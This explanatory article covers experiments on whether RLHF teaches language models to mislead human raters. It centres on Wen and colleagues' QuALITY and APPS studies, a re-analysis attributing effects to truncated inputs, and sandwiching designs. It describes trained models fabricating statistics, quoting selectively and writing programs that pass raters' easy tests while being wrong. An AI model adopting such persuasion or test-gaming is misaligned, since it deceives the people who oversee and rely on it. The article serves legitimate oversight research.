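# Tasks with known answers for studying how AI models mislead human raters

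## What a known answer lets an experiment measure

Tasks with known answers let researchers check the judgment of the people who rate AI models. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on human raters, who read a model's output and judge whether it is correct or which of two outputs is better. Raters make mistakes, and some wrong answers are more convincing than others. When a model's ratings rise after a round of training, the model may have become more accurate, or its wrong answers may have become harder to spot. To find out which, researchers use checkable tasks, whose answers can be verified without relying on the raters' judgment, such as reading questions with a stored answer key, programming problems with a set of tests, and mathematics problems with verified solutions. Raters judge the model's answers without seeing the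 key, tests or solutions, and researchers then use these to count how often the raters accepted a wrong answer.

Much of the worry is about open-ended tasks, such as writing a research plan. There is no agreed way to decide whether a plan is right, so researchers can't count the raters' mistakes. They use checkable tasks as stand-ins for these open-ended ones.

### Correctness, rating and reward

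The problem arises from a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is part of what Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on large amounts of web text. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, divides the method into two parts. In the first, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers use these preferences to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. In the second, developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. They usually fit the reward model under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers an answer with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Fitting means finding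 the scores that best reproduce the recorded choices, so whether an answer is true affects its score only as far as it affected those choices.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between true correctness, the human rating and the reward used in training. Developers want true correctness, but establishing it typically takes several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive to do on a large scale. Human ratings in practice come from individuals in a hurry. The reward is usually the output of a reward model, because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much. The reward therefore approximates the human rating, which is itself an imperfect guide to correctness.

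Training directly optimises only the reward, and its effect on human ratings and correctness depends on which flaws in the reward the model finds. Sometimes the flaw is one that only the automatic score has. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarising system whose developers rewarded it with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. It learned to write barely readable summaries, which raised the reward, but anyone who looked at the output could reject it. A flaw that the reward model has learned from human raters is more serious. If people tend to believe confident arguments with plenty of quotations, the reward model will score such arguments highly, and a language model trained against it may learn to produce them for wrong answers too. Reward and human ratings then rise together while correctness stays the same.

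Wen and colleagues call this outcome unintended sophistry, or U-Sophistry, to distinguish it from cases where researchers deliberately build a misleading model. They report it in both reading and programming tasks. However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) attributes much of the effect to faults in the training set-up.

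Developers often use an answer key as the reward itself, which they call a verifiable reward. An experiment on misled raters can't do this, because a model trained on the key would no longer be learning from anyone's judgment. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) explain this reasoning in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which uses mathematics problems and puts a weaker language model in the rater's place. They keep the reference answers out of training, except in one comparison run, because they want to imitate a situation where no such answers exist. Measuring accuracy against those answers let them see it fall as the judge's reward rose.

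### Four rates and a worked example

A little algebra shows why ratings cannot settle the matter by themselves. Let c be the share of a model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that raters accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. The share of all answers that raters accept is then

approval rate = c × t + (1 − c) × f.

Without a key, the approval rate is the only number in the equation that experimenters can observe. It rises if the model improves (c), if raters get better at recognising right answers (t), or if they get worse at catching wrong ones (f). With a key, experimenters can also measure c, t and f, and can calculate three more rates. The rater error rate is the share of all judgments that are mistaken, counting both wrong answers accepted and right answers refused. The false positive rate is f itself, the share of wrong answers that raters accept.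 False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used this measure to compare kinds of explanation.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Raters accept 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. After training, the model still gets the same 50 right, but raters now accept 42 of the right answers and 33 of the wrong ones. A different course of training instead raises the number of right answers to 85. Raters then accept 69 of the right answers and 6 of the 15 wrong ones.

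| | Before training | After training, more persuasive | After training, more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 50 | 50 | 85 |
| Right answers accepted | 40 | 42 | 69 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 33 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Rater error rate | 30% | 41% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 66% | 40% |
| False trust | 33% | 44% | 8% |

A developer who saw only the approval rate would see the same 15-point gain for both trained models. For the persuasive model, 13 of those points come from wrong answers. For the accurate model, raters still approve two in five wrong answers, as they did before training, but the model gives far fewer of them.

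Raters can also do well on one rate and badly on another. If they accept every answer without checking, and the model is right 90% of the time, their error rate and false trust are both 10%, much better than in the first column of the table, but their false positive rate is 100%. False trust depends heavily on how often the model is wrong, which is why Palod and colleagues showed every participant four correct and four incorrect answers. They also warn that low false trust does not necessarily mean good judgment, because someone who rejects nearly every answer will rarely trust a wrong one but will be of little use.

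The false positive rate comes closest to measuring persuasion, but it may also rise when a model learns to answer the easy questions. The remaining wrong answers are then to harder questions, and raters may accept more of them for that reason alone. Wen and colleagues therefore compute the rate only on questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training. The worked example meets this condition in the persuasive case, where the model gets the same 50 questions wrong both times.

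### Where the known answers come from

All of this arithmetic assumes that the key is right. Keys come from different places, and they fail in different ways.

For reading questions, the answer key is a human judgment made under better conditions than the raters get. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, a set of multiple-choice questions on stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Three or five people read each text in full, without a time limit, and answered its questions. The majority answer, counting the question writer's own, became the key. The researchers dropped questions that had no clear majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, leaving 6,737 of 7,620. When new readers answered a sample of 367 questions, their majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on the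 harder half. Because even careful readers sometimes disagree with the key, an experiment that scores raters against it will count some defensible answers as mistakes.

Answers to programming problems can be checked by running the program instead of relying on people to agree. A program counts as correct if it gives the required output on every one of a set of hidden tests, which neither the model nor the rater sees. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems and over 130,000 tests from sites where programmers practise and compete. The reliability of the answer key depends on how thorough the tests are. Some problems had only two, and a program that prints "YES" or "NO" can pass two tests by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues examined by hand the 12 two-test problems that an early model, GPT-Neo, had apparently solved,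 and found that 8 of the programs were wrong. They put the false positive rate at under 1%, because those 8 were among 886 wrong programs. Measured as false trust, the share of passing programs that were wrong, the same count gives 67% (8 of 12). The second figure matters more to anyone relying on the programs that passed, though both describe a weak model that failed almost everything.

Later collections use more thorough tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports cutting its estimated rate of false passes from 62% to 4% by generating extra tests and dropping problems with poor test coverage. False passes remain a problem, though. In *OJBench* (2025), a set of competition problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests grew.

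In mathematics, the key is usually a final answer that more than one person has reached. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced a widely used set of grade-school problems. Contractors wrote the problems and solutions, other workers solved every problem again, and the researchers repaired or discarded any problem on which the two disagreed. A second check on a smaller sample still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems, which the researchers take as an estimate of the share with serious errors or ambiguities. Such keys are probably the most reliable kind, but they cover only the final answer. A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and a rater who objects to the reasoning will be recorded as having made a mistake.

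### Putting the raters at a disadvantage

A reliable answer key is no help if the raters can find the answer themselves. If a competent reader has an hour with a short story, the model's arguments hardly matter. Experimenters want to know what happens when a model's work is too long or too difficult for the person checking it, so they have to create that situation on purpose.

The simplest way to keep raters from finding the answer is a time limit. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes for a question about a QuALITY story, which takes an ordinary reader 15 to 30 minutes to read. They allowed ten minutes for a program, which raters could run on their own tests. Rushed readers had already done badly on the QuALITY questions when Pang and colleagues built the dataset. They gave a separate group 45 seconds per question, and on half of the questions most of the group chose wrongly. A time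 limit is easy to set and vary, but the raters lack only time and could have found the answer if they had been allowed to keep reading.

Another method is to create an information gap by showing the model material that the rater does not see. In the reading tasks of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), models argue over a question about an article while the judge sees only the passages they quote, and a tool confirms that the quotations are genuine. The gap is wide and the experimenter controls it exactly. But Kenton and colleagues consider it too artificial to rely on alone, since they expect future systems to exceed people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in what they have read. Unlike a gap in what the judge has read, a gap in reasoning is hard to close by showing the judge more material.

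In the third kind of gap, the expertise gap, everybody has the same material but the rater understands it less well. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to questions from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. These graduates knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-specialists about little-known scientific and technological developments, with arguments written by the model Claude Opus 4.5. Of the three gaps, this one is closest to the situation people worry about. It is also the hardest to control, because some participants will turn out to know the subject. Carro and colleagues therefore record each person's belief before showing the arguments, so that they can separate the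 effect of the arguments from what the person already thought.

### Sandwiching

An experimental design called sandwiching includes both the expertise gap and the source of truth. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it in detail and ran a first, simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task.

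The design needs a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, using whatever method of supervision is under test. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts judge how well they did. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a group with no clinicians and no access to the medical literature trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. Clinicians would then grade the result. The ban on earlier help makes the exercise informative, because people supervising a system more capable than any expert would have nobody to ask.

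In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues used answer keys instead of experts, which made the study far cheaper but limited it to multiple-choice questions. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong. On specialised exam questions, people scored 57% alone, the assistant scored 66% at its best, and people using the assistant scored 75%. On QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates were 90% for experts on the exam questions and 93.5% for readers with unlimited time on QuALITY, so the assistant's help closed more than half the gap in each case.

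The key also revealed overconfidence in the answers that would otherwise have looked most reliable. When the participants' pooled answer carried the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

The study was small, with five participants per task, and the gap took some effort to maintain. In each group, one participant did so well unaided (84% and 89%) that the researchers excluded their data, since someone who outperforms the model doesn't count as a non-expert for this purpose. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Nobody supervising a model on an open-ended task would have that kind of feedback.

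Some later work still uses experts. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the expert's only role is to grade how closely a document matches what the non-expert user wanted. The greater difficulty now is finding tasks on which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which human judges worked with a model that was already highly accurate, and the forms of help it tested gave them no overall advantage. A model that accurate makes few errors for a non-expert to catch. Once a model outperforms the experts too, their judgments no longer reliably measure the truth, and the experimenter needs an answer key that does not depend on anyone knowing more than the model.

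## Reading questions with an answer key: the QuALITY training experiment and its re-analysis

Wen and colleagues used questions from QuALITY to look for unintended sophistry in reading tasks. Their raters accepted far more of the model's wrong answers after RLHF than before. Another team later found that the training code cut the stories so short that the model could rarely have worked out the right answer. The implications for RLHF in general depend on how much of the result this fault caused.

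### The questions and their key

Three quarters of the QuALITY texts are stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. The rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Each question has four options. One easy question asks whether a character called Russell most fears being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, or living forever. Pang and colleagues wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching the text for a phrase, so they paid the writers a bonus for each question that careful readers got right and most readers limited to 45 seconds got wrong. They sorted 500 of the questions by the reasoning required and found that 28% called for interpretation or understanding symbolism.

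The careful readers also named the best distractor, meaning the wrong option that came closest to being right. Wen and colleagues kept only this option and the correct one, so a model that guesses will be right half the time. The readers often disagreed about which distractor was best, so some pairs are probably easier than others.

The key contains some errors. The question writer's answer differed from the majority answer on 274 of the original 7,620 questions, about 4%, before Pang and colleagues removed the unclear ones. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people read the stories, argue over the questions and then rate the keyed answers. Participants rated the keyed answer ambiguous 10% of the time and wrong or probably wrong about 3% of the time. Counting each ambiguous case as half right, Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect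 judge would match the key on about 92.5% of questions. They had used only questions on which every careful reader agreed with the key, which should have removed many of the bad ones. The true ceiling may be higher, because a judge can match a faulty key by guessing what the question writer had in mind. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which also uses the dataset, recommends keeping only questions that a high share of the careful readers marked as answerable.

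Errors on this scale matter little for Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which the model was right about half the time. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, about 5% of the answers marked wrong are in fact right, both before and after training. That cannot produce a 24-point rise in the false positive rate. The same errors would matter much more with a better model. Suppose a model is truly right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the key. Half of the answers marked wrong would then be correct, and a rater who accepted them would be judging well.

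### Training the model

Wen and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, an open language model Meta released in 2023. They first fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 531 answers with supporting arguments from Michael and colleagues' experiment. The people who wrote those arguments, many of them members of a university debating team, were trying to convince a judge who had not read the story. So even the "before" model in the comparison had been trained on persuasive writing.

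The team then built two reward models, which they call task-specific and general, and trained a separate copy of the language model against each. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 judgments of QuALITY answers, taken from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each judgment, someone read an answer and an argument for that answer, written by a person or by GPT-4, and decided without a time limit whether the answer was correct. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two models and pick the better one. The general reward model is closer to commercial practice because developers widely use these comparisons to rank chatbots.

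The training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the model. For each question, the language model chose an option and wrote an argument for it, and the reward model scored the result.

Wen and colleagues cared that this training was ordinary. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose. One team instructed a model to deceive people, and another trained a model to write code with subtle security flaws whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Wen and colleagues call such cases intended sophistry. A sceptic can say that these models only did what their makers told or trained them to do. Sophistry counts as unintended only if nothing in the reward, the training examples or the prompts deliberately steers the model towards bad behaviour. The later dispute is about whether the QuALITY training met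 that standard.

### Rating the answers

Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each practised on ten arguments. The researchers then dropped those with very low accuracy, especially anyone who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. Removing the most credulous people probably lowered the false positive rates.

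For each item, a rater had three minutes with the question, the two options, the model's answer and argument, and the full story. Raters rated their confidence that the answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted 75% and 100% as acceptance and everything else as rejection, including "I'm not sure". A rater who moves from unsure to fairly confident therefore raises the approval rate. Each judgment earned $3 if correct and $1.50 if not, so raters had a reason to be accurate. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

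The comparison used 250 questions for each reward model. On 200 of them, the original and trained models were both right or both wrong, in equal numbers. On the other 50, only one model was right. Wen and colleagues weighted the results to reflect how common each kind of question was. They calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, so it is based on roughly 100 questions.

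| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Rater error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% |

Correctness barely changed in either case. The two "before" figures differ although the starting model was the same, presumably because the sampling rule picked a different set of questions for each trained model.

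If half the answers were right both before and after training, which is close to what happened, the change in the share of wrong answers accepted equals the change in approval plus the change in error. With the general reward model, that comes to 16.8 points (9.4 + 7.4). This estimate covers all wrong answers and is smaller than the 23.5 points measured on the questions that both models missed. With the task-specific reward model, the estimate is 21.6 points, compared with a measured 24.1.

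Under the same assumption, the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers that raters accepted is one minus twice the error rate. Before training with the task-specific reward model, raters accepted right answers about 14 points more often than wrong ones. After training, they accepted right answers about 17 points less often, which is worse than random guessing. With the general reward model, the gap shrank from about 18 points to about 4. Some of the reversal with the task-specific model may be due to chance, but in both cases the raters had lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

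To check whether a few gullible raters had produced the effect, Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the language model before and after training. A paired t-test, which estimates how often a rise at least this large would appear if training had no effect on raters, gave p = 0.003 for both reward models. Raters used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, so spending less time on the trained model's answers does not explain the rise. Because these checks concern the choice of raters, they can't establish that a second training run with the same reward model would produce an equally misleading language model.

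### What made the wrong answers convincing

Wen and colleagues read the arguments alongside the raters' comments. Both the original and the trained models made up evidence, but the original model's was often irrelevant or nonsensical, while raters found the trained model's plausible. On a question about the effect of redirecting money towards open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with a page of economic figures in quotation marks, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. The rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

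The trained model also quoted real passages selectively. In a story about beings called Belphins, it defended the wrong answer, that they were an alien race rather than robots, by quoting fragments that seemed to support it. The original model did the same, but the rater noticed that its quotation was irrelevant to the question. Selective quotations are harder to catch than invented ones because a rater who searches the story will find the quoted words.

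The models also reasoned differently. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, an inconsistency that was immediately obvious. The trained model defended one option throughout. Its arguments still contained faulty claims about causes, but these were subtler. With the trained model, raters also marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. The pay scheme did not reward honest reporting of uncertainty, and Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities.

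These examples help explain how a wrong answer could pass, but Wen and colleagues chose them by hand and do not count how often each kind occurred. Some of the changes they describe, such as sticking to one conclusion, are also ones developers would want in a model that answers correctly.

To test whether the imperfect reward was to blame, Wen and colleagues also trained a control model with the answer key as its reward and had people rate its answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with either reward model. The reward did not encourage good explanations, and raters often found them unconvincing and chose "I'm not sure". Since that choice counts as refusal, weak explanations kept the false positive rate down. The control run suggests that the PPO code could train the model to answer correctly more often when the reward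 was accurate, but it does not explain why training with the two reward models failed to do so.

### The missing stories

Lukas Fluri began to answer that question during a 2024 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He and his colleagues had planned to build on Wen and colleagues' code, replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they ran the original reading experiment with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the published results. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known that the fine-tuned model they released chose B on 88.5% of questions even before RLHF.

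Chandna, Fluri and Carroll traced the problem to missing information. They posted their findings on a forum in December 2025, and the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference, published them in 2026. During PPO training, the code kept only the first 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in up to 4,096 tokens, eight and a half times as many, though many of the stories would still not have fitted.

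Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave the language model GPT-4o both the full and the shortened version of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 86 to 88% of questions. Human readers did not produce this figure, but a high one is to be expected when nine tenths of a typical story is missing.

The reward models had even less information. Each received the question, the two options, and the language model's answer and argument, but not the story. The task-specific reward model had also learned to score answers without the stories, so it could learn which arguments people had tended to believe but could not check a claim or quotation against the text.

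The original paper does not mention that the stories were shortened. An appendix lists the inputs at each stage of training, but it leaves the story out for both the reward models and the language model. The language model did receive the beginning of each story, so a reader could easily have taken the list as shorthand.

### Why an unanswerable question rewards persuasion

A simple formula captures what the missing stories do to training. Suppose that the average reward for an answer is

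reward = p × d + s.

Here p is the probability that the answer is right, and d is the extra score the reward model gives a right answer over a wrong one when the arguments are equally convincing. The last term, s, is the score the argument earns by being convincing. PPO will increase whichever of these it can.

Suppose d is 3 and a polished argument can add up to 2 points. If the model has the whole story and learns to read it well, p might rise from 0.5 to 0.9, which is worth 1.2 points, so the model can earn reward by being right as well as by arguing well. If the story is cut so that it no longer contains the answer, p stays at about 0.5 however well the model reads, and the model can't earn those 1.2 points. It can still earn up to 2 points for a polished argument, so training rewards only improvements to the argument.

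Withholding the story from the reward model also removes most of the reward for accuracy. The reward model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so d falls towards zero. Even a language model that had read the whole story would then earn no extra reward for answering correctly. Either fault alone would have this effect, and the QuALITY training had both. The fixed letters fit this account too. If A and B earn the same on average, a model loses no reward by settling on one letter and improving its argument for it.

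Neither fault was complete. About one question in eight was still answerable from the shortened story. A model can also pick up clues from the wording of a question and its options. The best model that Pang and colleagues tested without any passage answered 43.3% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The reward models may have learned some of these clues, so Chandna, Fluri and Carroll go slightly too far in calling it impossible for them to reward correctness. But such clues can't help a reward model recognise an invented quotation.

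In the control run, the answer key makes d large with or without the story, because the key already holds the information the story would provide. If that run used the same shortened stories, its gain in correctness must have come from the few answerable questions and from clues in the wording. The difference between the runs therefore fits a reward model that lacked the story as well as it fits one that had learned human weaknesses.

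Restoring the stories would not eliminate s. A reward model with the full text may still prefer a confident argument to a hesitant one, and training will still favor confident arguments. But accuracy would also raise the reward, and arguments that the text contradicts could score lower.

### Training again with the full stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training with the general reward model but made several changes. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which could not fit the full stories, with Llama 3.1, which can take in 128,000 tokens. They also had the language model reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original model chose first and argued afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

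They had changed several things at once, so they ran an ablation, a further test to isolate the effect of the stories. They kept the new model and the new prompts but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance.

| | Shortened story for the model, none for the reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer first | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly | Not run |
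| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Accuracy stayed near chance | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row is strong evidence that the missing stories kept the original model from becoming more accurate. With the same model and prompts, training produced almost no learning without the text and a large gain once it was restored.

The left-hand column shows that reward hacking, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll define as rising reward with falling accuracy, had already vanished in the ablation, before they restored the stories. Their test therefore does not support the claim in their summary that the hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information. Either the newer model or the instruction to reason first was enough to stop the decline. They did not test the two changes separately, and they point out that either explanation would make the original result fragile, since it would depend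 on one older model or one style of prompt.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's test for reward hacking checks whether accuracy fell, so it can miss unintended sophistry, which requires only that raters become easier to convince while accuracy fails to keep pace. A model whose accuracy stayed at 50% while its arguments improved would show no reward hacking on this test but would still mislead people. The ablation may have produced such a model, but only human raters could settle that, and the re-analysis did not include any.

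The same gap affects the successful run. A model that is right 72% of the time is more useful than one that is right half the time, but it still gets 28 answers in every hundred wrong, and it is unknown whether raters would catch more or fewer of those errors than before. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reply that a model must learn to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people in the same way, and Wen and colleagues' own hypothesis follows that order. Their argument makes a large effect on humans less likely in the repaired version but doesn't rule it out, because a model can become more accurate and more persuasive in the same run.

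The re-analysis covers only one of the two reading experiments. It leaves out the one that used the task-specific reward model, which had produced the larger rise in rater errors. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the team could run only one at a time. They expect that the same fault affected the omitted experiment, and the inputs in the code support this, but they have not measured the size of the effect. They also found shortened inputs in the programming half of the study, though the case for a fault there is less clear.

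### Whether the flaws belonged to the design

In a reply reported by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as part of the design. They argued that people who rate AI outputs also work with limited information, so a realistic imitation of human feedback should have the same limits. The first author, Jiaxin Wen, added that the human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had not been given the full story either.

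This is a reasonable defence of withholding the story from the task-specific reward model, which was supposed to imitate judges who lacked it. But judges in that line of research have help that the reward models did not. In Michael and colleagues' version, the interface highlights each genuine quotation, so a judge who has not read the story can still tell real quotations from invented ones. In the debates, an opponent who has read the story can also object. Without such help, a fabricated quotation is rewarded as much as a real one, so it is unsurprising that the trained model fabricated quotations.

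The defence works less well for the general reward model, which did not imitate judges of QuALITY answers. The defence also doesn't fit the people who rated the final answers, because they had three minutes with the full story and could search it, whereas the reward model had nothing to search. The raters' limited information also doesn't explain why the language model received less than a tenth of the story, since developers who want a model to answer questions about a document give it the document.

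Wen and colleagues have the better case on intention, since nothing in the published account suggests that they set out to teach deception. Their prompts did not ask for it, and their rewards came from real human judgments. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll place the result closer to intended sophistry because the set-up left the model little to learn except persuasion. That describes the incentive fairly, but the set-up came from a mistake in the code rather than an intention to mislead, and developers can make such mistakes too. The claim that the behaviour arose from "standard, innocuous practices" is more open to objection, because it is not standard for a task of this kind to train a model on questions that it cannot answer, with a reward that does not measure whether its answers are correct.

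Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from the reactions of users, whereas Wen and colleagues wanted to imitate the judgments of paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) presents a case study of the risks of training on user reactions. The disagreement over QuALITY is about how strong the incentive is when the model also has a fair chance to earn reward by answering correctly.

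The criticism does not invalidate the human ratings. Raters who had the story accepted 65% and 70% of the trained models' wrong answers on the questions compared, up from 41% and 47% before training. The models developed their arguments against an automatic scorer that did not have the story, yet those arguments misled people who did. This is good evidence that persuasion learned from an uninformed judge can carry over to a better-informed one, but weak evidence about how much persuasion a model would learn from RLHF if the scorer also had the story. Measuring that would require a new group of raters to judge, under the same three-minute limit, the 28% of answers that the more accurate model from the repaired training still gets wrong.

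## Programming problems with hidden tests: the APPS experiment

Wen and colleagues ran the same comparison on short computer programs. Training again left correctness almost unchanged, while the share of wrong programs that raters accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The missing text that undermined the reading experiment is a milder problem here. A different weakness is that the training reward contained no human ratings.

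### Why a few passed tests prove little

The problems come from APPS, a collection by Hendrycks and colleagues. They range from simple ones, such as counting the vowels in a string, to ones from the most advanced school and college competitions. Each has a written statement (about 293 words on average), a reference solution written by a person, and a set of tests. Wen and colleagues report an average of 34 tests per problem, but the test half of APPS averages 21.2, so they probably used a subset.

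A program can pass several tests and still be wrong. Suppose the task is to print the second-largest distinct number in a list, and a program sorts the list and prints the second-to-last item. Given 3, 8 and 5, it correctly prints 5, but given 7, 7 and 4, it prints 7 instead of 4. Only a test that repeats the largest number will reveal the mistake. Similarly, a program that compares every pair of numbers works well on a list of ten but may run out of time on a list of 100,000. People who set contest problems know these mistakes and write tests to catch them, but a rater with a few minutes usually tries something like 3, 8 and 5, which reveals neither.

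### A reward that imitates hurried raters

Wen and colleagues could not train a reward model for this task because they had no large collection of human judgments of programs. Instead, they ran a pilot study to see how raters worked. The raters relied heavily on tests they wrote themselves, an average of 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers based the reward on this behavior, giving a program 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were the ones that the most programs from the untrained model passed.

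They later compared the rule with their raters' verdicts. The correlation was 0.59, against 0.63 between two human raters and 0.49 between the full set of tests and the raters. The rule therefore predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as a second rater would, and better than the full set of tests did. The rule and the raters could still disagree, for example because raters can read the code while the rule only checks two outputs.

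The rule also gives the same reward to a full solution as to a program that handles only the easy cases. The faulty second-largest program would receive the maximum reward if neither easy test had a repeated largest number. Once a model passes the easy tests reliably, getting the difficult cases right does not increase its reward.

Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder 7B, an open model for writing code. They fine-tuned it on reference solutions to 2,148 problems, then trained it on 2,165 problems with PPO, the algorithm from their reading experiment, using the two-test rule as the reward.

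### Ten students, ten minutes a program

The researchers hired 20 raters, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten after a practice round. They dropped people whose verdicts seemed to be written by ChatGPT and people who rejected programs because they had typed the test input in the wrong format. All ten remaining raters knew Python well, and some had entered programming contests. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on inputs of their choice. The interface blocked copying to stop them from pasting the code into a chatbot.

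| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error rate | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. If correctness stays level, each extra right program that raters accept raises approval and lowers the error rate, while each extra wrong program they accept raises both. The nearly equal rises therefore mean that raters accepted right programs about as often as before, and that nearly all the new approval went to wrong ones. If about 35% of the programs were right, the share of all wrong programs that raters accepted must have risen by about 22 points, compared with 18.3 points on the problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

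The raters were at least as careful with the trained model's programs as with the original's, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests, with more variety. Nine of the ten still made more errors on the trained model's programs. The paired t-test gave p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, which is weak support from such a small group. The number of raters who got worse is slightly stronger evidence. If each rater had been equally likely to get better or worse, nine or more of the ten would have got worse only about 1% of the time.

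When raters accepted the trained model's wrong programs, they mostly chose 75% confidence rather than 100%. The pay makes this hard to interpret. A correct verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%, while a mistaken one earned $1 and $2. Someone who thinks a verdict is 60% likely to be right can expect $5.80 by choosing 100% and $3.20 by choosing 75%. A rater trying to earn the most should therefore always have chosen 100%, and those who chose 75% gave up expected earnings to express doubt. The accept-or-reject verdicts are safer to use, since raters could expect to earn more by giving the verdict they thought likelier, at either confidence level.

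### How the wrong programs got through

One program from the trained model passed all four tests its rater wrote, and the rater marked it correct with 100% confidence. The program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a rater tried. Wen and colleagues suggest that the trained model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write.

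Much of the effect could have a simpler cause, which is that training raises the share of wrong programs that pass the two easy tests. As an invented example, suppose that raters accept 55% of wrong programs that pass both tests and 10% of those that fail one. If training raises the share that pass both from 40% to 80%, the false positive rate rises from 28% to 46%, even though raters treat each kind of program as they did before. That rise of 18 points is the same size as the measured one. The model would not need to have learned anything about people beyond what the reward already contained.

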